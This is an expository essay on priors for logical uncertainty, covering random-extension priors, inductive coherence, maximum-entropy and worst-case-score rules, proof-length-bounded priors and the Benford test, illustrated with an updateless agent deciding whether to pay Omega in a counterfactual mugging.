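Let φ(1), φ(2), φ(3), ... be logically unrelated sentences, each as likely to be drawn as its negation. The prior gives each of them probability 1/2. Now add the information that exactly 90% of the sentences from φ(1) to φ(10^100) are true. The process still settles the sentences one at a time, with a fair coin for each. After about 2 × 10^99 of them, roughly half have come out false. Only 10^99 can be false, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 must all be true. If the process drew the sentences in a uniformly random order, each would have a 90% chance of being true. But it tends to draw short sentences first, so a short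 sentence such as φ(1) gets a probability of about 0.5.

The same thing happens with three sentences a, b and c of which exactly one is true. If the process settles a first, a is true with probability 1/2. If a is false, the process tosses a coin for b, so b and c each get probability 1/4. Treating the sentences alike would give each of them 1/3.

This applies conditioning correctly. If the prior treated all assignments of true and false to the 10^100 sentences as equally likely, conditioning on the 90% rule would give every sentence a probability of exactly 0.9. But the rule is itself a fairly short sentence that the process can draw. Fair coins would produce a frequency of exactly 90% with a probability of about 2^(−0.53 × 10^100), which is negligible compared with the chance of drawing the rule. So nearly all of the rule's probability comes from runs in which the process draws the rule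 or another short sentence implying it early on. Some of those other sentences fix the pattern completely, for example by making φ(n) true exactly when n is not a multiple of 10. But φ(1) is shorter than any of them and will usually come up sooner.

The effect also occurs with large numbers. Hahn's example is the remainder when a tower of sevens is multiplied by π, rounded down, and divided by 10^100. The remainder has about 100 digits and no evident pattern, but its definition is short, so the process is likely to reach the corresponding sentence early and give it a probability near 0.5.

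This could change how an agent responds to Omega. Suppose that 95% of the sentences are true, that Omega's coin is a sentence with a short description, and that Omega holds the 95% figure fixed in its counterfactual. At a probability of 0.95, paying loses $4.50 on average, so the agent should refuse. But an agent with this prior uses a probability of 0.5, at which paying appears to be worth $45, so it would pay.

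The participants thought the most promising idea was to change the form of the statistical information. The agent would learn that a sentence drawn from the list according to the weights μ is true with probability 90%, rather than that 90% of the sentences are true. But the formal language has no way to refer to μ, though it might be possible to add symbols for it. The participants also considered drawing whole groups of sentences together, or weighting sentences by how much they express as well as by their length, but Hahn doesn't describe any of these ideas as finished.

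### Drawing programs instead of sentences

Demski, Benya Fallenstein and Scott Garrabrant later modified the prior so that each draw could add infinitely many sentences. This matters for theories such as PA. Suppose the original prior starts from an empty base theory, so that the process has to arrive at PA by chance. After any finite number of draws it has kept finitely many sentences, and no finite, consistent set of sentences in the language of arithmetic implies all of PA's axioms. At every stage, then, some induction axiom does not yet follow, and a later draw could contradict it. The process arrives at PA only if this never happens, and the probability of that is an infinite product of factors below 1, which is zero unless the factors approach 1 very quickly.

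(Extra vocabulary gives a partial way round. A finite theory that also describes sets of numbers can imply every axiom of PA, but it will still leave open some cases of induction that use the new vocabulary.)

The modified process described by Garrabrant and colleagues draws Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. It feeds an endless string of random bits to a universal machine, which reads the beginning of the string as a program and the rest as that program's input. The process treats the program's output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite. If the whole list is consistent with everything kept so far, the process keeps it. Otherwise, it discards the whole list and draws another program.

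A particular program of k bits comes up first with probability 2^(−k). PA has infinitely many axioms, but a short program can print them all because they follow a fixed template. If that program takes 500 bits, PA as a whole has a probability of at least 2^(−500). *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* gives PA as the standard example of what the modification adds. Programs that print a single sentence can also be drawn, so every consistent sentence keeps a positive probability. The result is coherent for the same reason as before.

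Giving an infinite list positive probability lets an agent learn to trust a source of mathematical claims. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on be the sentences that some program prints, and let pₘ be the probability that the first m are all true. As m grows, pₘ falls, but never below the probability that the entire list is true. If that probability is positive, pₘ approaches a positive limit, so the ratio

P(sₘ₊₁ | s₁ ∧ … ∧ sₘ) = pₘ₊₁ / pₘ

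approaches 1. An agent that has checked enough of the program's claims will become nearly sure of the next one, even if its proof is too long to find.

### Respecting patterns before proving them

Coherence in the limit doesn't constrain the early stages of an approximation, so Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a condition that would make the probabilities reasonable before a proof is found. They call this condition inductive coherence. It began as "uniform coherence" in the series of posts *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, which soon replaced the original definition with a better one.

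The condition concerns sequences of sentences that are easy to write down. A sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on is quickly computable if some program prints the sentences in order and reaches φₙ in a time that is at most polynomial in n. Deciding whether φₙ is true may take far longer. Write Mₙ(φ) for the approximation's probability for φ at stage n. The approximation is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions, where ⊥ is a contradiction and all the sequences are quickly computable:

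1. Mₙ(⊥) → 0.
2. If T proves for every n that φₙ implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
3. If T proves for every n that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) → 1.

The sentence and the stage advance together, so the approximation must be close to right about φₙ by stage n, for all large n. Getting each sentence right eventually is not enough. A sequence may also repeat one sentence forever, and applying the conditions to such sequences shows that the limit of Mₙ is coherent.

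The third condition implies that if every φₙ is a theorem, then Mₙ(φₙ) → 1, however fast the proofs grow. This follows from putting ⊥ in the other two places. The condition also implies that if φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent, the difference between their probabilities goes to 0. Exactly one of φₙ, ¬φₙ and ⊥ is true, and exactly one of ψₙ, ¬φₙ and ⊥ is true, so the probabilities in each triple sum to 1 in the limit, and subtracting one sum from the other gives the result. The second condition is needed for sequences in which no two sentences can both be true. The probability that at least one of the first n sentences is true then converges, so the amount each new sentence adds to it goes to 0, and Mₙ(φₙ) → 0.

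For digits of π, the third condition eventually rules out the losing pair of bets that propositional coherence allows. Let Dₙ be the sentence "binary digit number 10ⁿ of π is 1" and D′ₙ the sentence that the same digit is 0. Under inductive coherence, Mₙ(Dₙ) + Mₙ(D′ₙ) → 1. The condition applies even when the digit is too far out to be settled by any proof the approximation examines at stage n.

The approximation also helps with predicting Omega. In a series of muggings, let Eₙ be the sentence "in case n, Omega's program predicts payment exactly when the agent's program pays". If PA proves every Eₙ and the sentences are easy to list, then Mₙ(Eₙ) → 1. If the probability of paying also stays bounded away from 0 and 1, the probability that Omega predicts payment approaches 1 given that the agent pays and 0 given that it refuses. The approximation therefore captures the link between a policy and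 its consequences that the coin-flip prior lacks, without running either program.

### Why the modified prior has this property

The proof begins with a computable version of the modified process. At stage n, this version draws 2ⁿ random strings, each 2ⁿ bits long, and runs the universal machine on each for 2ⁿ steps. It then starts with the first n axioms of T and goes through the output lists in order, adding each list that passes a consistency test. Mₙ(φ) is the probability that φ is in the resulting set.

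The test rejects a set of sentences if a proof of length at most 2ⁿ derives a contradiction from it. It also rejects a set if, for some sentence φ of length at most 2ⁿ, the set has a subset that would fail the test whether φ or ¬φ were added to it. This second check ensures that the process keeps exactly one of φ and ¬φ once it has drawn each on its own.

Now take a program that prints only theorems of T, with φₙ among its output by step 2ⁿ. If its code is 20 bits long, the chance that at least one of the random strings starts with that code is

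1 − (1 − 2^(−20))^(2ⁿ),

which is about 63% at n = 20 and above 99.9% at n = 23. Once drawn, the list could fail the test only because of something the process had already kept. But the list contains only theorems, so anything that contradicts it also contradicts T. With probability as close to 1 as we like, only a limited number of programs come before this one, and there are only finitely many contradictions to find among them and T. For large enough n, the test catches them all. The process therefore accepts the list, and with it φₙ, although the shortest proof of φₙ may be far longer than 2ⁿ.

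The third condition follows quickly from this. A program can print, for each n, the theorem "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true", and for large n the process will almost certainly have accepted it. The process will also almost certainly have drawn each of the three sentences and each of their negations separately. A program that prints φₙ alone must read n from its random input, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so a given string does this with probability at least a constant times 1/n². With 2ⁿ strings, at least one almost certainly does. Because of the test, the process must accept either each sentence or its negation, and it cannot accept a combination that conflicts with the theorem. Exactly one of the three sentences is then in the set, so their probabilities add up to nearly 1.

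For the second condition, we can group the complete extensions of T by the point at which the sentences φₙ become true. For each group, some program prints the correct truth value of every φₙ, and by the same argument the process almost certainly accepts these values for large n. The probability of φₙ therefore tends to 1 in every group where the sentences become true and to 0 in the group where they never do. The overall probability is a weighted average of these, so it converges too. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* attributes the original proof mainly to Fallenstein.

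*Why the Modified Demski Prior is better than the original* explains why the original prior cannot do the same thing by drawing the single sentence "everything this program prints is true". Suppose the program prints only tautologies. The original process may first draw the sentence "this program prints at least one false sentence", which is false but can be consistent with T. This is possible because some models of PA contain infinitely large numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in such a model the false sentence can appear at an infinitely late step. Once the process has added this sentence, it can never accept the claim that the program is reliable. It still eventually accepts every sentence that the program actually prints, so the final probabilities of those sentences are the same as under the modified prior, but it has to find them one by one. The modified process adds the printed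 sentences themselves, without any claim about "all steps", so no consistent sentence can block them.

The approximation requires an enormous amount of computation. Stage n uses 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 4ⁿ random bits, so an exact calculation of Mₙ has to cover 2^(4ⁿ) equally likely inputs. At n = 5 that is 2^1024, or about 10^308. Inductive coherence doesn't limit the computation per stage, since it only requires a pattern to show up in the probabilities by a certain stage. An agent could compute a great many digits of π in the time it would take to calculate the probability that the prior assigns to a statement about one of them.

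Inductive coherence also doesn't require probabilities to match frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of π. A sensible reasoner with no better information would assign 10% probability to that digit being a 7. Inductive coherence makes the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to nearly 1 along a suitable sequence of positions, but it allows 7 to get nearly all of that probability every time. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* discusses an algorithm called BenfordLearner, which learns such frequencies when a sequence has no other pattern that a fast program could exploit. But it was unclear whether the algorithm's probabilities for undecidable sentences converged. Combining the two properties was difficult because no program can tell in general which sentences are undecidable, but logical inductors later achieved both.

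### Choosing a stage for the commitment prior

If the base theory includes PA, both versions of the random-extension prior leave no uncertainty about D in the limit, so neither limiting prior can serve as a commitment prior.

Starting from an empty theory makes the digit used as the coin uncertain again, but only because arithmetic is uncertain too. The sentences about Omega's program then need not describe what the program does, so the agent loses its reasons for paying. Conditioning on the axioms of arithmetic to recover those reasons also settles the digit.

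The remaining option is to use an unfinished approximation. The agent would fix a stage n, early enough that the nth-stage test misses the proof that settles D, and use Mₙ as its prior from then on. The value of Mₙ(D) would then depend heavily on the universal machine. Suppose that only two programs bear on the digit, one that prints D and one that prints ¬D, and that the first is four bits shorter. The process is then 16 times as likely to draw D first, so D has a probability of about 16/17, or 0.94, and the agent refuses to pay. On another machine the difference might be three bits, in which case the probability is 8/9, or 0.89, and the agent pays. Inductive coherence gives no reason to prefer either machine, because it is a condition on what happens as n grows without bound. The approximation would still satisfy it if we replaced the output of the first million stages with arbitrary numbers.

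## Coherent priors chosen to assume as little as possible

With the random-extension prior, a difference of a few bits between two programs can decide whether the agent pays Omega. One response is to drop the sampling process and choose the coherent distribution that assumes the least beyond the known facts. In ordinary probability theory, the principle of maximum entropy selects such a distribution, but applying it to logic requires a further choice.

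### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a distribution that gives k outcomes the probabilities p₁, …, pₖ is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A distribution's entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and zero when one is certain. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the known facts. If all we know about a die is that its average roll is 3.5, every face gets probability 1/6. If the average is 4.5, the probabilities rise from about 5% for a one to about 35% for a six.

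If we give every case equal probability, the probability of a sentence depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Let A be a sentence that the theory leaves open. If the only cases are A and ¬A, each gets 1/2. Now add a sentence B that implies A but does not follow from it. The cases are then A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬B and ¬A. Each gets 1/3, so the probability of A rises to 2/3. Dividing A into k cases while leaving ¬A whole gives A a probability of k/(k + 1). If A were Omega's coin, dividing it into eleven cases would be enough to make the agent refuse. A language has infinitely many sentences, so no finite list of them gives a finest division whose cases we could treat as equally likely.

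### A prior that can confirm laws

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) ask what probability a sentence should get, given the probabilities of some other sentences, which they call the knowledge base. They work in higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties and functions as well as individuals. They conclude that "as uninformative as possible" has no absolute meaning in this setting, and define it relative to a starting distribution.

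"Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic" lists six properties that a probability distribution over sentences should have. The distribution should agree with the knowledge base, allow a consistent method of inference, and reduce to ordinary deduction when every given probability is 0 or 1. It should also let an agent learn by conditioning, reach the right beliefs in the limit, and confirm universal laws.

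The last wish rules out the most obvious way of assuming nothing, which is to treat the colour of each raven as an independent fair coin flip. After any number of black ravens, this prior still gives the next one a probability of 1/2 of being black. The chance that the next m are all black is 2^(−m), so an agent with this prior is certain from the start that a non-black raven exists. The law that all ravens are black has probability 0, and no evidence can raise it.

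Hutter and colleagues avoid this with two conditions. The first is the Gaifman condition, under which the probability of a universal claim is the limit of the probabilities of finite conjunctions of its instances. The second is the Cournot condition, which requires a positive probability for every sentence that has a "separating" model, roughly one where any two different properties or functions differ on some object that the language can name. They named it after Antoine Augustin Cournot, a nineteenth-century mathematician who held that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen.

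Under the Gaifman condition, the prior probability that a law's first n instances all hold falls toward the law's own probability as n grows. The Cournot condition keeps the law's probability above zero. Together, the conditions make the law's probability given those instances approach 1, which the random-extension prior does not guarantee. Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can confirm every universal law with a separating model exactly when it meets both conditions.

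A stronger Cournot condition would give positive probability to every sentence that has a model, but this can conflict with the Gaifman condition. For example, "PA is inconsistent" has models if PA is consistent, but in all of them the supposed proof of a contradiction has an infinitely large code number that no numeral names. The random-extension prior over PA gives this sentence positive probability, whereas the Gaifman condition requires its probability to be zero.

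To show that a suitable prior exists, Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have a separating model, choose one such model for each, and give the ith choice a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. This prior meets both conditions, but it is hard to describe as assuming little, because at least half of the probability rests on a single model, chosen arbitrarily for whichever sentence comes first in the list.

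### Staying close to a starting distribution

Let ξ be a starting distribution of this kind. To measure how far another distribution P departs from it, let κ range over the combinations that affirm or deny each of the first n sentences. The relative entropy is

KL(P‖ξ) = lim Σ P(κ) log [P(κ)/ξ(κ)] as n → ∞.

The relative entropy between P and ξ is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Hutter and colleagues choose the P with the smallest relative entropy among those that match the knowledge base. Dividing A into more cases no longer changes its probability, because ξ already fixes how much probability each case gets.

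The solution rescales ξ. Suppose that ξ(R) = 0.5 and the knowledge base gives R probability 0.8. The new distribution multiplies every probability inside R by 1.6 and every probability outside it by 0.4, so for any other sentence Q,

P(Q) = 0.8 ξ(Q | R) + 0.2 ξ(Q | ¬R).

If the knowledge base gives R probability 1, the second term disappears and the method is just conditioning on R. The same holds for any finite list of sentences known with certainty. So when the known facts are axioms, minimising relative entropy gives the same result as ordinary conditioning, and for given axioms that result depends only on the choice of ξ.

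### Limits on computing these priors

Constructing ξ requires knowing which sentences have separating models, and no program can decide this in general. Even with that information, 1% accuracy would take about 100 components of the mixture, since the weights after the first m add up to 1/(m + 1). Hutter and colleagues also warn that a program refining its answer has to extend its earlier choices, because if it made different choices each time, its beliefs could converge to the wrong limit. They call their example of a reasoning agent "fictitious" because so many of its steps are incomputable, and they leave approximating those steps as an open problem.

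The Gaifman condition is a more basic obstacle, because a prior that is coherent over PA and meets it must assign probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, and no program can approximate such a prior. In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir, who used a similar framework, proposed counting a prior as definable if a formula of arithmetic defines its values on simple empirical sentences, which are combinations of statements such as "observation 7 was a black raven". Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic in the language. The proposal also doesn't help with Omega's coin, because D, the sentence that the nth binary digit of π is 1, is pure arithmetic.

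A more modest aim is to meet the condition only for the simplest laws. A Π1 sentence states that every number passes a test that a program can carry out. An example is "this program never halts". A Π2 sentence states that for every number x there is a number y for which the pair passes such a test. An example is "this program halts on every input". Will Sawin and Demski proved a result about these sentences at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), if an agent's confidence in every true Π1 sentence approaches 1 as it sees more examples, and its beliefs have some plausible coherence properties, then it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

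A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let Mₙ(φ) be the nth guess of a program that approximates P, and suppose P gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. Let G be the Π2 sentence "for every m there is a stage n > m at which Mₙ(G) is below 1%". If G were false, Mₙ(G) would stay at or above 1% after some stage m, so its limit P(G) would be at least 1%. But the Π1 sentence "Mₙ(G) is at least 1% at every stage after m" would then be true and have probability 1. It implies ¬G, so P(G) would be 0, a contradiction. G is therefore true, which means Mₙ(G) drops below 1% infinitely often and P(G) is at most 1%. The same argument works for any smaller threshold.

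The argument needs only two coherence conditions: a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The conclusion doesn't apply to the random-extension prior over PA, because that prior assigns probability below 1 to some true Π1 sentences, including the consistency of PA. The worry for an updateless agent is that it might reject a good successor program because its prior assigned probability near 1 to the program eventually failing to answer. However, G is an artificial sentence, and the result doesn't show that the prior would be wrong about programs anyone would want to run.

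### The best score in the worst model

Scott Garrabrant proposed a rule that needs no starting distribution. It needs only sentence weights μ(φ) like those of the random-extension prior. The score of an assignment P in a model M of the theory T is

Score(M, P) = Σ μ(φ) log₂ P(φ) + Σ μ(φ) log₂ (1 − P(φ)),

where the first sum covers the sentences that are true in M and the second covers those that are false. The rule is to choose the P whose lowest score in any model is as high as possible. Giving every sentence probability 1/2 scores −1 in every model, so the best assignment never scores below −1.

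Garrabrant proved that exactly one assignment is best and that it is coherent, although the rule doesn't require coherence. For instance, if P(φ) differed from P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), adjusting the three numbers suitably would raise the score by the same amount in every model, so P would not be the best. More generally, an assignment is coherent exactly when no change improves its score by at least some fixed positive amount in all models. The largest such improvement therefore measures how incoherent an unfinished approximation is.

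The rule is also a form of maximum entropy. Of all the coherent assignments, the one it selects has the largest value of

Σ μ(φ) H(φ),

where H(φ) is the entropy of the two outcomes φ and ¬φ under P. This avoids the problem of dividing A into cases, because the rule adds up the uncertainty about each sentence separately. But the total then depends on which sentences carry the weight.

Two unrelated sentences A and B show this. If the only weights are 0.4 on A, 0.4 on B and 0.2 on A ∧ B, the best assignment gives all three probability 1/2, for a score of −1 in every model. A and B then have the same truth value with probability 1, so learning one settles the other. Treating them as independent fair coins would give A ∧ B probability 1/4, and the score in a model where both are true would be −1.2. If the weight of 0.2 is instead on the sentence "A and B have the same truth value", the best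 assignment again gives all three weighted sentences probability 1/2, but this makes A and B independent.

The full rule gives weight to every sentence, so the actual prior is a compromise among their effects. The resulting prior matters to an updateless agent because the value of paying Omega depends on how strongly the prior links the agent's policy to Omega's prediction.

This prior differs from Demski's random-extension prior, although a reader conjectured that they were the same. In a small example, exactly one of three sentences is true, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each weight is split equally between the sentence and its negation. The first sentence has probability 0.375 under Demski's prior and about 0.397 under Garrabrant's rule.

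Garrabrant did not think his prior was nearly as good as the random-extension prior, in either its original or its modified form. He republished his prior because he found its properties interesting. Its treatment of simple laws appears to be a weakness. If a sentence φ is true in some model, its probability under the rule must be at least 2^(−1/μ(φ)), since otherwise the score in that model would fall below −1. For a sentence of weight 1/1000, this guarantees a probability of only 2^(−1000), whereas the random-extension prior guarantees 1/1000. An agent could therefore need about a thousand bits of evidence, instead of ten, to start taking such a law seriously.

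### Least-committed priors and the digit of π

Both constructions minimise assumptions only about what the axioms leave open, so once the axioms include arithmetic, they settle D as every coherent prior does. Measured by entropy, the digit then carries no information, because only one value is possible. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent distribution as the final state of knowledge of a reasoner who could think forever, and this description applies even to the coherent distribution that assumes the least. Benson-Tilsen's comparison between thin priors and maximum entropy would need a measure that counts the result of a computation as information.

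Adding P(D) = 1/2 to the knowledge base doesn't help either, because a coherent prior can satisfy it only by giving arithmetic a probability below 1. If the digit is 1, arithmetic fails in every world where Omega might pay out, so the agent can't use arithmetic to work out what Omega's program would predict there. If the digit is 0, arithmetic fails in the worlds where Omega asks for the $10.

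## Distributions that know only short proofs

Every coherent prior over PA assigns probability 1 to the digit's true value, however little it assumes about other matters. A natural response is to require the prior to respect only the logical relations that a reasoner could discover within some limit.

### From full coherence to bounded coherence

Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) made an early proposal of this kind. It responded to Savage's complaint about remote digits of π by requiring probability 1 only for logical truths that a person knows to be logical truths. This also changes what counts as a sure loss. The usual defence of the probability axioms is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible case. For someone who has not computed a digit, its other values are still possible, so losing a bet on it is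 bad luck and not a sign of irrationality.

Hacking sets the limit at whatever a person knows. Gaifman's 2004 paper *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* gives the idea a more mathematical form. His agent can consider only a restricted set of sentences, and its probabilities need to respect only deductions that stay within that set. Hahn's finite-memory mathematician is the same type of reasoner.

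For an updateless agent, the limit can be on the length of proofs. Take a finite list S of sentences and a limit L. Go through every way of marking the sentences in S true or false, and discard a marking if some proof of fewer than L symbols derives a contradiction from it and PA's axioms. If the remaining markings are equally likely, then

P_L(φ) = (number of remaining markings in which φ is true) / (number of remaining markings).

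In the mugging, let S contain D, "the agent pays when asked" and "Omega predicts payment", which gives eight markings. If Omega runs the agent's program, a short argument shows that the last two sentences agree, because the same program gives the same output on the same input. This leaves four markings. If every proof that settles D is longer than L, D is true in two of the four, so it has probability 1/2. Omega's prediction matches the policy in all four, so paying is worth the full $45. The prior keeps the coin uncertain and still contains the consequences of paying. Neither a coherent prior over PA nor the coin-flip prior can do both.

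Bounded coherence also removes the losing pair of bets on D and D′. A short proof shows that a binary digit is either 0 or 1 and not both, so if both sentences are in S, their probabilities add up to 1.

### Which sentences are on the list

The probabilities depend on S as well as L. Let E be an unrelated claim, and add the sentence "D and E" to the list without adding E. If D is false, the new sentence must be false, but if D is true, the new sentence can be true or false, so D is now true in two thirds of the markings. Adding four such sentences, each with a different unrelated claim, raises the odds of D to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94, and the agent refuses to pay. Adding the four claims themselves to the list as well returns the probability of D to 1/2.

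We might try to avoid choosing a list by including every sentence. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* does this, following a proposal by Fallenstein. We toss a fair coin for each sentence, and if the results contain a contradiction no longer than L, we toss all the coins again. Only finitely many sentences are short enough to appear in such a contradiction, so the tossing eventually ends. Any sentence longer than L keeps its probability of 1/2.

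Proofs much longer than the limit still constrain this version. Each line of a long proof is a sentence with its own truth value. If the lines are short, then marking the premises of a step true and its conclusion false creates a short contradiction. The markings therefore have to make each line true in turn, however many lines the proof has. "Intelligence Metrics" points out that L then acts as a limit on memory, because only the "thickest" step of a proof matters.

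This is a problem for a coin made from π, because a program can compute the nth binary digit of π using memory roughly proportional to the number of digits in n, although it may take an enormous time. The lines recording its run are short, so a modest L is enough to settle D. To keep D uncertain, we have to leave those intermediate lines off the list or use a coin whose computation needs a lot of memory.

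### Three attempts at a 2013 workshop

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes work on this problem by Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano. They wanted an agent to inherit a "logical prior" from creators who lacked the power to compute the digit. The agent should pay Omega but still compute the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet.

Slepnev and Christiano's first attempt resembled the random-extension prior with a weaker test. It built a theory one axiom at a time and checked only that the theory had no short proof of a contradiction. This process can reach a point where it can add neither a sentence nor its negation. Suppose the limit is 100 lines and the theory's shortest proof of a contradiction takes 180, so the theory passes the test. There may be a lemma A that takes 90 lines to prove and leads to a contradiction in another 90. Adding A then produces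 a contradiction in 90 lines, and adding ¬A produces one in 91. They considered adjusting the earlier probabilities to compensate, but abandoned the idea because a sentence's probability might then oscillate without reaching a limit.

The approximation to the modified random-extension prior in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* avoids such dead ends with its second check. In the example, that check would reject the theory because of a 180-line proof of a contradiction, well beyond the nominal limit. So a truncated random-extension prior can avoid getting stuck, but the length of the proofs it searches no longer shows exactly which logical facts it accounts for.

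The second attempt replaced the cut-off with a score. It used complete theories, which could be inconsistent, and a probability distribution over consistency constraints. A theory's "quality" was the probability that it satisfied a constraint drawn from that distribution, so consistent theories had quality 1. The quality of a sentence was the highest quality of any theory containing it.

One choice of constraints makes quality depend only on the length of a theory's shortest contradiction. Let constraint k forbid contradictions of at most k symbols, and give it weight wₖ. A theory whose shortest contradiction has ℓ symbols satisfies the constraints below ℓ and no others, so

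quality = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_(ℓ−1).

With wₖ = 2^(−k), even a theory with a ten-symbol contradiction has a quality of 0.998, hardly worse than a consistent one. Weights that penalise short contradictions heavily but tolerate long ones must lie mostly around some intermediate length, which then serves the same purpose as L but with a less sharp boundary.

Slepnev and Christiano gave up on quality for another reason. They wanted to use it to determine what would follow if a digit of π were different, and tried defining "A counterfactually implies B" to mean that "A and B" has the same quality as A. But PA has quality 1 whether you add the claim that PA is consistent or the negation of that claim, so on this definition PA counterfactually implies both. Quality also isn't a probability, since a sentence and its negation can both score 1, and it doesn't provide expected utilities.

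The third attempt, successful according to the notes, samples proofs. The agent starts with a weighted collection of theories, such as PA with D added and PA with ¬D added. One of these is inconsistent, but a proof that exploits the contradiction must include the long computation of the digit. To evaluate a program B, the agent repeatedly picks a theory and then a random valid proof in it, with probabilities that depend on the proof's length. It considers only proofs of statements of the form "if the agent runs B, the utility is u". The probability of each u is the share of these proofs that conclude the utility is u. The agent runs whichever program has the highest expected utility.

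Letting the agent choose a program instead of an answer solves the problem of the ordinary bet. If it had to choose an answer, it would treat the digit as a coin flip and bet without computing it. But a program that computes the digit and bets accordingly wins in both theories, so the agent prefers that program.

The method works only "given a suitable prior" over theories, and the notes leave that prior open. It also favours outcomes that are easy to prove. Suppose each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of selection, and only the shortest relevant proof in each theory matters. If D is false, the proof has to cover Omega's prediction as well, which might make it four symbols longer. PA with D added then supplies 16/17 of the relevant proofs, even if the two theories have equal weight. Paying appears to lose

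(16 × 10 − 100)/17 ≈ $3.53

on average, and the agent refuses. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), Demski wrote that he didn't see how the workshop's prior would give him the properties he wanted, and he constructed a different one.

### When a proof arrives late

An agent whose prior accounts only for short proofs must decide what to do when it finds a longer one. In the earlier toy case of the random-extension prior, A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬B and ¬A ∧ B have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the agent then proves ¬(A ∧ B), conditioning on this result removes the first combination, so the probability of A becomes 0.3/0.7, or 3/7.

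The agent could also restart the sampling with ¬(A ∧ B) as an axiom. Drawing that sentence then makes no difference. A has a weight of 0.4, and the two sentences that rule it out, ¬A and B, have a total weight of 0.4, so A gets probability 1/2. Conditioning gives a different result because it discards the runs in which the process drew A first and B next. After a restart, the process keeps A in those runs and rejects B.

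Demski describes this difference in *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*. He and Garrabrant first noticed it in his own prior, then found it seemed to affect every alternative they came up with. For a finite set of axioms, they could define the prior with those axioms as the original prior conditioned on them. Demski thought this missed the point, because a program approximating the prior would still incorporate each new proof in a way that didn't look like conditioning.

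The discrepancy can make an updateless agent distrust its later calculations. Suppose that after the agent proves ¬(A ∧ B), someone offers it a ticket for 46 cents that pays $1 if A is true. A policy of buying the ticket in this situation has an expected loss of about 3 cents under the original prior, but an expected gain of 4 cents under the rebuilt one. The earlier agent therefore has a reason to stop its later self from using the rebuilt prior, even though the later self proved the theorem correctly.

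Christiano's "paradox of ignorance" suggests that more computing power could be a disadvantage. Two agents want to know whether ψ(x) holds for every number x, which is true but unprovable in PA. They use the same prior and have a machine that checks one value of x at a time, taking longer for larger values. The weaker agent quickly observes many successes and becomes more confident in the general law. The stronger agent already proved those cases while computing its prior and gave them probability 1, so it learns nothing when the machine confirms them and has to wait for the larger values. The paradox disappears if proving a case raises the probability of the law as much as observing it would, but Demski warns that this is harder to arrange than it sounds.

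*The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* considers treating every proof as an ordinary observation. The agent starts with the coin-flip prior and conditions on logical relations as it proves them. If φ implies a sentence ψ that has not come up before, the odds of φ halve, because ψ now has to be true whenever φ is. If ψ implies φ instead, the odds double. There are always new sentences of both kinds, such as "φ or χ" and "φ and χ", so the odds keep halving or doubling, and the probability of φ can converge only to 0 or 1. If φ is undecidable, whoever orders the proof search can make the probability converge to either one.

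It is less clear whether this happens when the agent imposes all contradictions up to a given length at once. In the comments on "Intelligence Metrics", Demski argued that it does. If X starts at probability 1/2 and the agent rules out the combination of Y, "Y implies X" and ¬X, where Y and "Y implies X" are new sentences, the probability of X rises to 4/7. This can be repeated with infinitely many choices of Y. The post's author replied that if no axiom mentions X, the symmetry between X and ¬X should keep the probability of X near 1/2 at every length limit. This seems right for the example, since the combination of Y, "Y implies ¬X" and X has the same number of symbols, and ruling it out cancels the change. But the symmetry doesn't extend to sentences that the axioms constrain, and the discussion ended without a proof either way.

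Replacing the fair coins with random programs creates another difficulty. Even with access to random bits, a program has probability 0 of printing a complete and consistent set of truth values for arithmetic, so conditioning the distribution on all of logic is undefined. Fallenstein suggested using machines that can solve the halting problem, but the resulting distribution is not approximable. With a finite limit, conditioning is defined, because ruling out finitely many contradictions leaves a positive probability.

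### The Benford test

Equal weights on the surviving markings may also be poor estimates. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) proposed a minimum standard for any method that quickly assigns probabilities to sentences. It uses the sequence "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1", where n is the number of arrows. One arrow means taking a power, so the first number is 3³ = 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of that many threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

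All these numbers are powers of 3. The first digit of 3ᵏ is 1 exactly when the fractional part of k log₁₀ 3 is less than log₁₀ 2. These fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k runs through the whole numbers, so about 30.1% of all powers of 3 (exactly log₁₀ 2) start with a 1. This is an instance of Benford's law, which gives first digit d a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). A method passes the Benford test if its probabilities for the sequence converge to log₁₀ 2.

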